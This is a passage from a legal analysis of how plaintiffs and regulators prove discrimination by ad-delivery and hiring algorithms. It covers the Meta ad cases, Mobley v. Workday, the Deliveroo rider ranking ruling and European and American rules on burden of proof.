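The federal standing rule does not bind state courts. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), the California Court of Appeal revived a suit by Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman who said she had missed insurance advertisements because of her age and sex. She sued under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, California's law against discrimination by businesses. She still had to allege that the discrimination affected her personally, but it was enough to allege that she used Facebook, wanted information about insurance and did not receive it on equal terms. She claimed that insurers used Facebook's tools to exclude people by age and sex, and that Facebook's delivery algorithm also relied on those traits. The court allowed her case to proceed without deciding whether her allegations were true.

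In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta in Washington, D.C.'s local court, with no individual plaintiff. It alleges that Meta steers advertisements for for-profit colleges towards Black users and those for public colleges towards white users. The suit concerns only how Meta delivers advertisements, so it does not depend on any advertiser having chosen an audience by race.

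Meta argued that the organisation had not identified a specific consumer who could have sued. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court rejected this argument in her July 2025 *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. The District's consumer protection statute lets a public interest organisation sue for a class of consumers if it has a sufficient connection to their interests, and she accepted "Black Facebook and Instagram users in the District of Columbia" as a description of the class. Meta also objected that the complaint did not say how many Black users had received such advertisements, if any. Williams treated that as a question about the strength of the case, not standing.

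The organisation relies on the District's human rights and consumer protection statutes, two of the local laws that Opiotennione had invoked. She had sued in federal court, where a local statute cannot relax the constitutional test for standing.

Brody (2025) explains the rest of the ruling in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*. Williams held that the allegations, if proved, would amount to both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, and that Meta could also have deceived users by telling them they were getting the advertisements most relevant to them as individuals. Brody led the legal team that developed the case, so he is not neutral about its importance. He described the case as pending in November 2025, and there appears to have been no final judgment by early December 2026. The Equal Rights Center must still prove that the steering happens.

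### Paired testing

Civil rights groups have long sent pairs of testers, such as one Black and one white applicant, to ask a landlord about the same flat. If the landlord treats them differently, the groups have evidence that would not otherwise exist. Vargas and her friend did something similar on Facebook, whether or not they meant to. Researchers now more often reverse the arrangement by placing two advertisements and checking who receives each one.

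In support of the college case, Brody cites *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024), which compared advertisements for public and for-profit colleges. Black students make up 25 per cent of enrolment at American for-profit colleges and 14 per cent at public ones, and the researchers tested whether Meta's algorithm would reproduce that difference.

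Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an advertisement, so they had to infer it:

1. They took names from North Carolina's voter records, which include race.
2. They built an audience of 15,000 Black voters from one group of regions and 15,000 white voters from another.
3. They ran the two advertisements at the same time, with the same audience and a budget of $50 each, for 24 hours.
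4. They used Meta's report of where people saw each advertisement to work out how many viewers were Black and how many were white.
5. They repeated the test with the regions swapped, in case location explained the result.

The measure is a difference between two shares:

D = share of Black viewers for the for-profit college − share of Black viewers for the public college

Both advertisements might reach an audience that is 60 per cent Black because fewer white people are online that day, or because other advertisers bid more for white users. D would then be zero. Running the advertisements together cancels out anything that affects both equally, so any remaining difference is probably due to the platform's own choices.

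With neutral pictures and almost identical wording, D was positive in all six tests and statistically significant in five. It was generally larger with pictures of students like those in the colleges' real advertisements, rising in one pair from 7 to 11 percentage points. The researchers also tested private colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Black users made up 52 per cent of the audience for DeVry University's advertisement and 44 per cent of the audience for Colorado State University's.

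Such a gap is unlikely to arise by chance. The combined share of Black viewers is 48 per cent, so if each advertisement reached 1,500 people, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.48 × 0.52 × 2/1,500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 8-point gap is more than four times as large, and the researchers required only 1.64 standard errors for significance.

A test like this is strong evidence about how the platform treats groups, but it has limits. The auditor has to infer each viewer's race from location, and the method needs a source like North Carolina's voter records. The auditor also sees only the totals that Meta chooses to report. The paired advertisements can still differ in other ways, such as how well people know each college. Imana and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing unselective colleges with online courses and an audience in another state, but could not eliminate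 it. The result applies only to the advertisements and dates they tested, and Meta can change its model at any time.

The test also does not establish standing in federal court, because the testers in this design are advertisers and nobody has withheld an advertisement from them. They can help prove a case only if someone else has standing to bring it.

### Job advertisements in the Netherlands and France

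Two European equality bodies accepted test advertisements as evidence without asking for an individual who had missed a job. Both cases came from research by Global Witness, a campaign group, which posted advertisements for real jobs on Facebook in several countries in 2022 and 2023. Its figures came from Facebook's Ad Manager, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*. Meta reports viewers' sex to advertisers, so Global Witness did not have to infer it, whereas the American researchers had to infer race.

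MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, across the countries tested, men made up 90.9 per cent of the people who saw advertisements for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6 per cent of those who saw advertisements for jobs such as preschool teacher. A surplus of men on Facebook could explain the first figure but not the second, because it would have raised the men's share of both audiences. Comparing the two kinds of advertisement therefore works much like a paired test.

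In the Netherlands, Global Witness and the women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann filed a complaint against Meta. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. According to the complainants' lawyers, in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, the Institute held that the research established a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. It also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it. Meta acknowledged that the algorithm may use data about sex, and MediaLaws notes that it learns from users' clicks. A woman who wants to be a mechanic may therefore miss a vacancy because other women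 have not clicked on similar ones.

In France, the women's organisations Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures complained jointly with Global Witness, using its 2023 findings. The Défenseur des Droits, the French rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 and gave Meta three months to act, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported in November that Meta disagreed. Neither body's finding binds Meta as a court judgment would, or compensates anyone who missed a vacancy.

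Deciding whom to compensate would be difficult. Suppose a mechanic's job is advertised to 50,000 men and 50,000 women, and 1,000 people see it. At roughly the rate Global Witness found, 909 of them are men and 91 are women. If delivery had been even, 500 women would have seen it, so 409 women missed out because of the skew. But 49,909 women did not see the advertisement, and nearly all of them would have missed it anyway. Each has less than a 1 per cent chance of being among the 409, so even overwhelming evidence of discrimination against women as a group is almost no evidence that it affected a particular woman.

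### Checking Meta's own figures

Meta has the data to measure skewed delivery without waiting for someone to test it. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, it agreed to measure this skew for housing advertisements, and it later added employment and credit advertisements. It did not extend the system to education advertisements or to users in Europe. A Global Witness campaigner told CNN (2025) that it was "outrageous" not to apply the American changes globally.

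The system compares each group's share of an advertisement's views with that group's share of all the advertising the eligible audience saw in the previous 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If men and women each account for 50 per cent of the earlier views, and men account for 91 per cent of the views of an advertisement for a mechanic's job, the variance is ½ × (0.41 + 0.41), or 41 per cent. The system adjusts the bids when it finds an imbalance, to bring the shares closer together. The settlement required a variance of no more than 10 per cent by sex for 91.7 per cent of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and by estimated race for 81 per cent of them.

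The eligible audience contains only people who meet the advertiser's criteria. Someone in Opiotennione's position, whom the advertiser had already excluded, would not appear in the calculation at all. (US platforms have since restricted demographic targeting for housing, jobs and credit, so delivery is now the more important stage for these advertisements.)

Imana and colleagues identify further weaknesses in their 2025 study. The target counts views rather than people, so Meta could improve the figures by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few women. It could also meet the target by showing the advertisement to fewer men, without helping anyone. In their tests on real advertisements, the system reduced the variance, but each advertisement reached fewer people for the same money.

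An outside reviewer, whom Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, checked compliance every four months. Meta gave the reviewer totals for each housing advertisement, and the reviewer repeated the calculation and compared the results with the targets. The reviewer could confirm Meta's arithmetic but had no access to the internal data and little way to tell whether the totals were true. Imana and colleagues suggest adding test advertisements to the review so that the reviewer has some figures that don't depend entirely on Meta's reports.

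## Job applicants who do not know whether software scored them

Unlike Neuhtah Opiotennione, a rejected job applicant asked for a job and was turned down by the employer. But the applicant still cannot tell whether a recruiter or software ruled her out.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main American test of what applicants can do when they do not know whether software scored them. Workday sells software that employers use to advertise jobs and collect applications. Its optional AI features compare each applicant with the job. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. He did not sue any of the employers that had rejected him.

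### A hundred rejections in place of a record

Mobley had no score or ranking to show the court. He alleged in his first complaint that employers using Workday had rejected all of his 80 to 100 applications. The court dismissed the complaint on 19 January 2024 but let him amend it (Law and the Workplace, 2024). Judge Rita Lin found that he had not identified a specific practice that caused a disparity (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*).

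In his more detailed second complaint, Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs of many kinds, that he was qualified for all of them, and that employers had turned him down for every one at the screening stage. Some rejections arrived outside business hours or within an hour of his application. He also alleged that Workday had trained its AI on biased data. In July 2024 Lin held that "the sheer number of rejections", their timing and the alleged training data together made it plausible that Workday's algorithms were rejecting him for something other than his qualifications.

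An applicant's number of rejections is weaker evidence of biased software than it looks. Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) that, according to testimony, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers for every 100 applications. If each of 100 applications had an independent 7.6 per cent chance of success, the probability that all would fail would be 0.924¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 2,700. But one person's applications are not independent, because much the same CV goes to every employer. An applicant with a 2 per cent chance each time would have a 13 per cent chance of 100 straight rejections, even without biased software. There must be many such applicants among hundreds of millions of applications.

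The timing is better evidence, since a rejection within an hour suggests that nobody read the application. But it does not show whose rule the computer applied. An employer might have told the system to reject everyone without a nursing licence, and Lin did not think Workday would be liable for applying the employer's own criterion. Mobley therefore has to show that Workday's own AI played a part, not just that a machine was involved.

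### Suing the vendor as the employer's agent

The federal discrimination statutes apply to employers, their agents and employment agencies. Workday argued that it was only a software provider and so was none of these. Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, but she let the disparate impact claims continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. According to Akin Gump, Workday's customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Lin reasoned that if the software merely applied the employer's criteria, Workday would be no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer used to sort applicants by age.

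The agent theory greatly helps an applicant who has no records. Mobley could sue one company instead of more than a hundred, and he did not need to know beforehand which employers had switched on the AI features. The theory also gave him a common practice to challenge, which is the advantage Kim and Eisler see in suits over algorithms. But Workday is liable only if its software took part in the decision, so an applicant also has to prove that it did, which he cannot see for himself.

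The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley at this stage. It has since deleted the guidance it relied on, and an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. Mobley's lawyers have to get the evidence themselves.

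### Who was "denied employment recommendations"?

In February 2025 Mobley asked the court to let his age claim proceed as a collective action. An American age discrimination collective includes only people who opt in, whereas an ordinary class action for damages usually includes everyone in the class unless they opt out. The judge first decides whether the claims look similar enough to justify notifying other people. After the two sides exchange evidence, the defendant can ask her to review that similarity more strictly and break up the group.

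Lin granted the first step on 16 May 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". She defined that phrase by three conditions:

1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
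2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received the result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

Workday objected that it does not make recommendations, so the group had no members. Lin pointed to Workday's website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations" and described a feature called Candidate Skills Match. The feature extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. It can also report that a score is pending or that it cannot score the application. In Lin's view, someone marked "low" could count as denied a recommendation. She left the two sides to work out whether "good" or "fair" would count too.

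The third condition is met when an employer receives the score, even if nobody reads it. For example, if a recruiter fills the job from the first twenty applications and never sees that the software gave the two-hundredth a low score, that applicant still belongs to the group.

Lin accepted this because she treated the injury as the loss of an equal chance to compete. Applicants seeking an order to stop the practice did not have to show that they were qualified or would have got the job, only that a discriminatory system had processed their applications and that they intended to apply through Workday again. She relied on the *Northeastern Florida Contractors* line of cases. Those cases had not helped Opiotennione two months earlier, but they fit people who have applied.

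Lin warned that qualifications might matter for damages. Workday was not contesting standing at that stage. Her reasoning also applies only to people whose applications the AI had processed, so somebody still had to identify them.

### Finding the members

Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period. It argued that it could not in practice identify the group's members, because its contracts barred it from looking at applicants' data and it had no way to determine their ages.

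Lin was not persuaded. Workday could see which customers had enabled AI features. It hosted the applications, and its contracts made an exception for court orders. With a customer's consent, it could look up a particular applicant's Candidate Skills Match score. Graduation dates could often be used to estimate age. The applicants were therefore better placed than someone who had walked past a police camera, because a record probably existed for many of them, though they could not search it themselves.

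The next dispute was over HiredScore, a company that Workday acquired in 2024. Its two AI features are Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reported that Workday wanted to leave out people whom these features had processed, partly because it had bought HiredScore after Mobley sued. Workday also said that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms. On 29 July 2025, Lin included these people for now and left the technical differences for the later, stricter review. She gave Workday until 20 August to list the customers that had enabled the features, according to PPC Land.

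In May, Lin had preferred targeted notice, sent to people whom the data showed were probably affected. She would consider a public announcement only if that proved impossible. By late August she had settled on a public announcement followed by screening, in three stages set out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025):

1. An applicant fills in an online form naming the employers she applied to through Workday.
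2. An independent administrator compares those names with a confidential list of employers that used the AI features. If there is a match, she may join the lawsuit.
3. The two sides ask the employers whether the software recommended her.

Applicants had to type in the employers' names because Workday did not want to reveal its customer list. In her *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025), Lin accepted that publishing the list could harm the company, even if it didn't show which customers used AI. But she made Workday pay for the extra work of identifying employers from what applicants typed, and supply a list of common misspellings and abbreviations. The plaintiffs had to pay for the notice, which appeared on social media rather than on Workday's platform.

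It is sensible for the applicant and Workday each to supply what they know, without either having to show the other everything. At the start, the applicant only has to have been over 40 and to have applied through Workday, so she does not have to claim that software scored her.

An applicant can pass the second stage even if the software never scored her. If she applied to a hospital in 2021 and it first switched on Candidate Skills Match in 2023, the software could not have scored her application at the time, but she could still join because the hospital would be on the list. The third stage is meant to catch such cases, but it requires disclosing her name to the employers she applied to, which might put off someone who still hopes to work for one of them.

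The court approved the notice plan in December 2025, and people had until 7 March 2026 to opt in, according to KCCR Radio. More than 15,000 did. Nobody knows how many people were eligible, but if there were ten million, about one in 670 opted in. Messaging every applicant through Workday's platform would surely have reached more people, though it would also have invited many whom the AI had never scored.

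### The rulings of 2026

In January, one week before the plaintiffs were due to ask for a class action on their wider claims, they requested six more months. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) recorded that they blamed Workday for handing over data late or incompletely, which they said had made them postpone "virtually all depositions". Judge Lin said the evidence suggested their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

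On 6 March Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Workday had made the argument in seeking to dismiss parts of a new complaint, which had added three named plaintiffs. Accepting it would have ended the collective action. In July she refused to let Workday appeal on the point before the end of the case.

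MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026) reported that Lin dismissed other claims against Workday, under California's employment discrimination law and the federal disability statute. The disability ruling covered only one plaintiff's claim, and she let the plaintiffs amend both that claim and the Californian ones. That plaintiff had cancer and asthma, but the complaint did not explain how the software could have detected either condition, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

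The amended complaint alleged that hiring software can pick up indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave or a work history that fits treatment and recovery. On 22 June Lin allowed this claim to continue, but she decided only that it fell within the permission she had given to amend. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, covers the rest of the ruling. Lin kept the claims under California law, including those of people living elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in California. Under that law, Workday can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, even if the employer has not first been found liable. She struck out a new race claim by an Asian American plaintiff, and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own job applicants, because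 the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either.

A ruling on evidence on 29 May may matter more than any of these. Workday had tested its software for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the data. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected it because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results, as Maatman and colleagues explain. The ruling denied the plaintiffs the material that bore most directly on whether the tools disadvantage particular groups, and they had to make that case from other data, although a company may well need confidential legal advice about its own software.

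### Workday's reply: no evidence of a score

The plaintiffs asked the court on 14 September to certify nationwide classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In two filings on 10 November, Workday opposed the classes and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

The company mainly argues that "there is no evidence" its AI processed applications from the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined the case. It says the plaintiffs' own statements describe the same outcomes (rejection or silence) from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. On those figures, fewer than one in five of the employers could have used the features on anybody.

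If applicants hear the same thing from employers that use the software and employers that don't, they can't tell from a rejection alone whether the software scored them. The matching responses don't show that the software is harmless, because rejected applicants will describe rejection wherever they applied. It would be more useful to compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer.

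Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained contains no ages. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. Both are serious gaps in an age discrimination case, but the first stems from the way Workday says its tools work. It told Fortune (2025) that they compare only the qualifications in an application with those the employer wants, and are not trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. A system can disadvantage older people without data on anyone's age, and leaving age out of the records makes this harder to check. Lin had suggested graduation dates as a substitute, but an age estimated from them is easier to challenge than a recorded birth date.

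Workday also denies that it makes hiring decisions. It argues that recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. Two different companies built the disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer configures them for itself. In 2025 Judge Lin answered similar arguments by saying that a common system can have a provable overall effect even if the effect varies between employers. But that was at the lenient first stage, and she now has to look at the evidence.

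The "no evidence" claim is stronger as an argument about the burden of proof than as an account of what happened. Workday acknowledged in 2025 that it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer agreed. But Judge Lin ruled that summer that the plaintiffs would have to show the software had not recommended them. If they cannot get the scores from the employers, they may lose the collective even though many scores exist. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If the collective is broken up, its members would have to sue individually, which few people would do over a job they might not have got anyway.

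### *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*: a right to be told about the score

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a lawsuit filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold, a hiring software company, creates profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). They rely on consumer-reporting law, which Congress wrote with credit bureaus and background checks in mind. If a score is a consumer report, an employer must tell the applicant in writing before obtaining it, get her permission, and give her a copy before rejecting her because of it.

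The plaintiffs would have to show that Eightfold had scored them, but not that the software is biased or gave them low scores. An employer that obtained a high score without telling the applicant would also have broken the rules. If the plaintiffs win, future applicants would learn that they had been scored from a notice instead of a lawsuit.

The main difficulty is deciding whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, a business that assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. A vendor can argue that it only helps employers read the applications they receive, much as a spreadsheet would. The plaintiffs' case is stronger if the vendor adds outside information or evaluates applicants by its own methods. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that algorithmic scores of workers could fall under the rules for consumer reports, but it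 withdrew that guidance in May 2025, so the court will have to decide without it.

The more Workday's software contributes of its own, the more Workday looks like an agent under *Mobley*. Similar facts could help show that a company like Eightfold produces reports. A vendor that wants to avoid both theories has to argue that its AI adds very little, which conflicts with how it would describe the product to customers.

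### *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*: the same application with a new birth date

One applicant proved, without seeing any records, that software had rejected her because of her age. In 2020 Wendy Pincus, who was over 55, applied to teach English online for iTutorGroup, which tutored students in China. The form asked for her date of birth, and the company rejected her immediately. She applied again the next day with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical information, and the company offered her an interview.

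The EEOC sued iTutorGroup in 2022, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had turned away more than 200 qualified American applicants as a result. The company denied wrongdoing but settled in 2023 for $365,000. Since the form had asked everyone for a birth date, the applications it received should have shown who else the rule had rejected.

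Her experiment was convincing because she changed only one thing and the answer reversed. It worked because the software applied a fixed rule to a box on the form. An applicant who suspects Candidate Skills Match has no such box to change. They could remove their graduation date and earliest jobs, but that would also change the experience the software compares with the posting. They also wouldn't see the resulting score.

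She would also need far more applications. Suppose applications that appear to come from younger people lead to an interview 12 per cent of the time, and equivalent ones from older people 8 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, an investigator would need nearly 900 applications of each kind. An organisation could send that many by inventing applicants, but a person looking for work could not.

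### Would the employer have kept the score?

Someone who suspects a score and asks in time may find that the employer was obliged to keep it. Three sets of rules are relevant:

| Rule | What the employer must keep | For how long | Does it cover a score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rules on race, sex and disability discrimination (29 CFR 1602.14) | Personnel records it has made or kept, including applications | One year from the record or the decision, whichever is later | Probably, if the employer stored it |
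| Federal rules on age discrimination (29 CFR 1627.3) | Records it makes, obtains or uses about applications and refusals to hire, including tests it considered | One year from the decision | Probably, if the employer obtained or used it |
| California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025 | Applications, selection criteria and data from automated decision systems | Four years from the record or the decision, whichever is later | Yes, as data resulting from the system |

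The federal rules predate this kind of software and do not mention scores. They require employers to preserve records but not to create them, so an employer whose system displays a ranking and then recalculates it for the next vacancy could say that it had nothing to keep. An employer might also argue that a score on the vendor's servers, which its recruiters never opened, was not a record it had made or used. The Californian rules make these arguments much harder because they explicitly cover the data that an automated system uses or produces. But they do not clearly require employers to log whether a recruiter looked at the score, and an applicant would need that information to show that the score affected her.

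The one-year retention period is also short for someone who does not know she has a claim. If an applicant formally complains to the EEOC, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case ends. Without a complaint, an employer could have deleted a 2021 score in 2022, four years before the deadline for joining the collective against Workday. A four-year retention period is more realistic for people who learn of a claim from a social media advertisement.

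An employer can keep a score without telling the applicant about it. According to Mills, Connecticut will require fuller notices from October 2027, covering a hiring tool's purpose, its trade name and the kinds of data it uses. An applicant who has read such a notice would at least know what to ask for. Separate Californian privacy rules go further and, from January 2027, will let people ask how an automated system reached a decision about them, including in hiring. But those rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they would not cover an employer whose recruiter genuinely reviews the score and the application before rejecting someone.

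## Shifting the burden of proof to whoever holds the records

Three Italian trade unions won a discrimination case against the food delivery company Deliveroo without naming any rider its software had harmed. The Bologna labour court issued its order on 31 December 2020 (Tribunale di Bologna, 2021). The unions had to show roughly how the software ranked riders and why that put strikers at a disadvantage. The burden then shifted to Deliveroo, which failed to prove that it did not discriminate.

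### How Deliveroo ranked its riders

Deliveroo's riders could book their work sessions a week ahead. Every Monday the calendar opened at 11 am to the 15 per cent of riders with the best scores, at 3 pm to the next 25 per cent, and at 5 pm to everyone else, who chose from what was left. One rider, Antonio Prisco, testified that he could book as many as 40 hours when he was in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third.

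The score had two parts, reliability and participation. Reliability fell if a rider booked a session and did not log in within 15 minutes of its start. Participation depended on how often the rider was available between 8 pm and 10 pm from Friday to Sunday. Riders could log in only from inside the delivery zone, so a striker could not protect her score by logging in at home and refusing orders. A rider who missed a booked Saturday evening session lost points, whether she was on strike or ill, and might have to book later the next week.

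Judge Chiara Zompì considered this indirect discrimination because a rule that applied to everyone equally put strikers at a particular disadvantage. She treated union activity as a form of "belief", one of the grounds protected by Italian equality law. This mattered because the more favourable rules on proof and collective claims apply only to the protected grounds, as Purificato (2021) points out in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*.

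Under those rules, a union can sue in its own right over collective discrimination if nobody can directly and immediately identify the people affected. The victims had to be an indefinite group, and here they were all the riders who had joined a strike or might want to. The unions also had to represent the interest at stake, which the judge established from their statutes. Deliveroo objected that the unions had not proved that any rider was a member. The judge held that they did not have to prove this or describe an actual case of discrimination.

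Most of the facts were undisputed, and Deliveroo accepted that missing a booked session lowered a rider's score. The main disagreement was about cancelling less than 24 hours in advance, which Deliveroo said had no effect. But the company never explained how it calculated the scores. Zompì held that Deliveroo had to prove that late cancellations had no effect, because it was the party with access to the evidence.

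She had other reasons to reject Deliveroo's account. Its own website warned riders that a late cancellation could lower their statistics, and its only witness conceded that this was possible. The case therefore only modestly supports the idea that a company can lose because of secrecy alone.

Deliveroo could still have won by showing that the rule had a legitimate aim and was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. It argued that it neither knew nor wanted to know why riders missed sessions, and that this suited a relationship with self-employed people. But it corrected riders' scores after certain accidents and when its own system crashed. Zompì concluded that Deliveroo had chosen to ignore every other reason.

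Deliveroo had dropped the ranking in November 2020, so the judge could not order the company to stop using it. She ordered Deliveroo to publicise the ruling and pay the unions €50,000. *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' Deliveroo rider ranking algorithm* quotes the company's response that "not a single case of objective and real discrimination emerged" at the trial. That is a fair description of the evidence, but the unions did not need to prove one. The drawback is that no rider received compensation for lost shifts.

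### Three rulings behind the Bologna decision

Under EU equality directives, once a claimant establishes "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred, the defendant must disprove it. The EU's Court of Justice developed this rule in cases about ordinary employers, long before anyone applied it to software.

*Danfoss* (1989) concerned a Danish manufacturer that paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Employees knew their total pay but not how the company calculated it. A union compared the wages of 157 workers and found that the men earned 6.85 per cent more on average. The Court held that an employer must prove its pay system does not discriminate if the system totally lacks transparency and a woman also shows that, across a relatively large number of employees, women earn less on average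 than men.

In *Feryn* (2008), a director of a Belgian company that installed garage doors said publicly that it would not hire "immigrants" because customers did not want them in their homes. The Belgian equality body sued without identifying any applicant the company had turned away. The Court held that such a statement could be direct discrimination even without an identifiable victim, because it was likely to deter people from applying. The employer then had to show that its actual hiring did not match the statement. EU law allows member states to let organisations sue in this situation but does not oblige them to.

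Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer, applied twice for the same kind of job at a German company. It rejected her both times without an interview and would not tell her whom it had hired, if anyone. In *Meister* (2012), the EU Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information. But a court could consider the refusal to disclose anything, together with her suitable qualifications and the lack of an interview, when deciding whether to presume discrimination. Such a refusal may not be enough, since Germany's Federal Labour Court still rejected her claim in 2013.

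### The two-step test applied to one applicant

These rules produce a test with two steps:

1. The claimant must prove facts from which a court could conclude, if it heard no explanation, that the defendant had discriminated.
2. The defendant must then prove that it did not. If the claim is that it treated someone worse because of age or race, it must show that this characteristic played no part. If a neutral rule caused the disadvantage, it can try to justify the rule.

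Suppose Marta, who is 57, applies for a planning job at a logistics company and is rejected. If she can prove only her age and the rejection, she fails at the first step.

Now suppose the company has published figures showing that its screening software passed 96 of 800 applicants under 50 to a recruiter (12 per cent), but only 6 of 200 applicants aged 50 or over (3 per cent). If both groups had passed at the overall rate, about 20 of the older applicants would have reached a recruiter. With those figures, Marta could probably get to the second step.

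The company could answer by showing that the software was switched off for her vacancy. It could also identify the criterion that excluded older applicants and show that the job required it. If it has deleted the settings and cannot identify the criterion, it will probably lose, even if the job did require it.

The test helps someone like Marta, who knows that the company rejected her application but not why. It does much less for someone who cannot show that anything happened to her. A woman who sues over a police scan still has to prove that the police scanned her, although a court may infer it from other facts, as in *Glukhin*. The Bologna unions avoided this problem because Italian law let them challenge the rule on behalf of a group.

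### *Efobi*: what a court can infer from silence

The UK Supreme Court's *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021) shows how much a claimant must still prove before the burden shifts. Mr Efobi, a Nigerian-born postman with computing qualifications, alleged race discrimination after making more than 30 unsuccessful applications for management and IT jobs at Royal Mail. Royal Mail called two managers who knew how its recruitment worked in general, but nobody who had rejected him.

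The claimant's lawyers argued that the Equality Act 2010 had removed his initial burden, because its wording is "if there are facts" where earlier statutes used "the complainant proves facts". The judges unanimously disagreed. A tribunal must consider evidence from both sides at the first step, but the claimant loses if the necessary facts are not proved. The tribunal must also ignore the employer's explanation at this step, so it cannot hold a missing explanation against the employer. Letwin and Rendall (2022), in *Efobi v Royal Mail Group*, also read the ruling as keeping the two steps separate.

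The ruling still allows some adverse inferences at the first step. Lord Leggatt thought tribunals should use common sense when a witness is missing, for example by asking whether the witness was available and what they could have said. Efobi wanted the tribunal to infer that the successful candidates were of a different race and that the recruiters knew his race. The judges saw no good reason to infer either from the recruiters' absence. Even together, the two facts would have shown only a difference in race and a difference in treatment, which was not enough to shift the burden.

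This ruling and *Meister* mostly concern different kinds of silence, though they seem hard to reconcile. Royal Mail had not explained its reasons, while Meister's prospective employer had refused to give her information. A rejected applicant would therefore be wise to ask specific questions, such as whether software scored her application and how many people over 50 got an interview. A refusal to answer might support an inference about those facts, but a general failure to explain the rejection would not.

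People rejected by software would often have Efobi's problem. There may be no recruiter to call as a witness, and an engineer could truthfully say that nobody at the company knew the applicant's race. Statistics like those in *Danfoss* would help a claimant more than the absence of a witness would, but she would have to get them first.

### Missing time sheets and lost data in the United States

American law can shift the burden of proof to employers that fail to keep records. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), workers at a Michigan pottery claimed pay for time they spent walking to their benches and preparing for work. The company had no accurate record of that time. The Supreme Court held that workers who prove they did unpaid work can estimate how much, if the estimate is a reasonable inference from the evidence. The employer must then prove the exact amount or show that the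 estimate is unreasonable. If it can do neither, the court can award approximate damages.

For example, a worker might estimate 20 minutes of unpaid preparation on each of 240 shifts, or 80 hours in total. An employer without time sheets would have to show that preparation took less time. Congress soon restricted claims for walking and preparation time, but the rule on proof survived. In 2016 the Supreme Court let workers at a Tyson Foods pork plant rely on average times that an expert calculated from video observations, because the company had not recorded how long they spent putting on protective gear.

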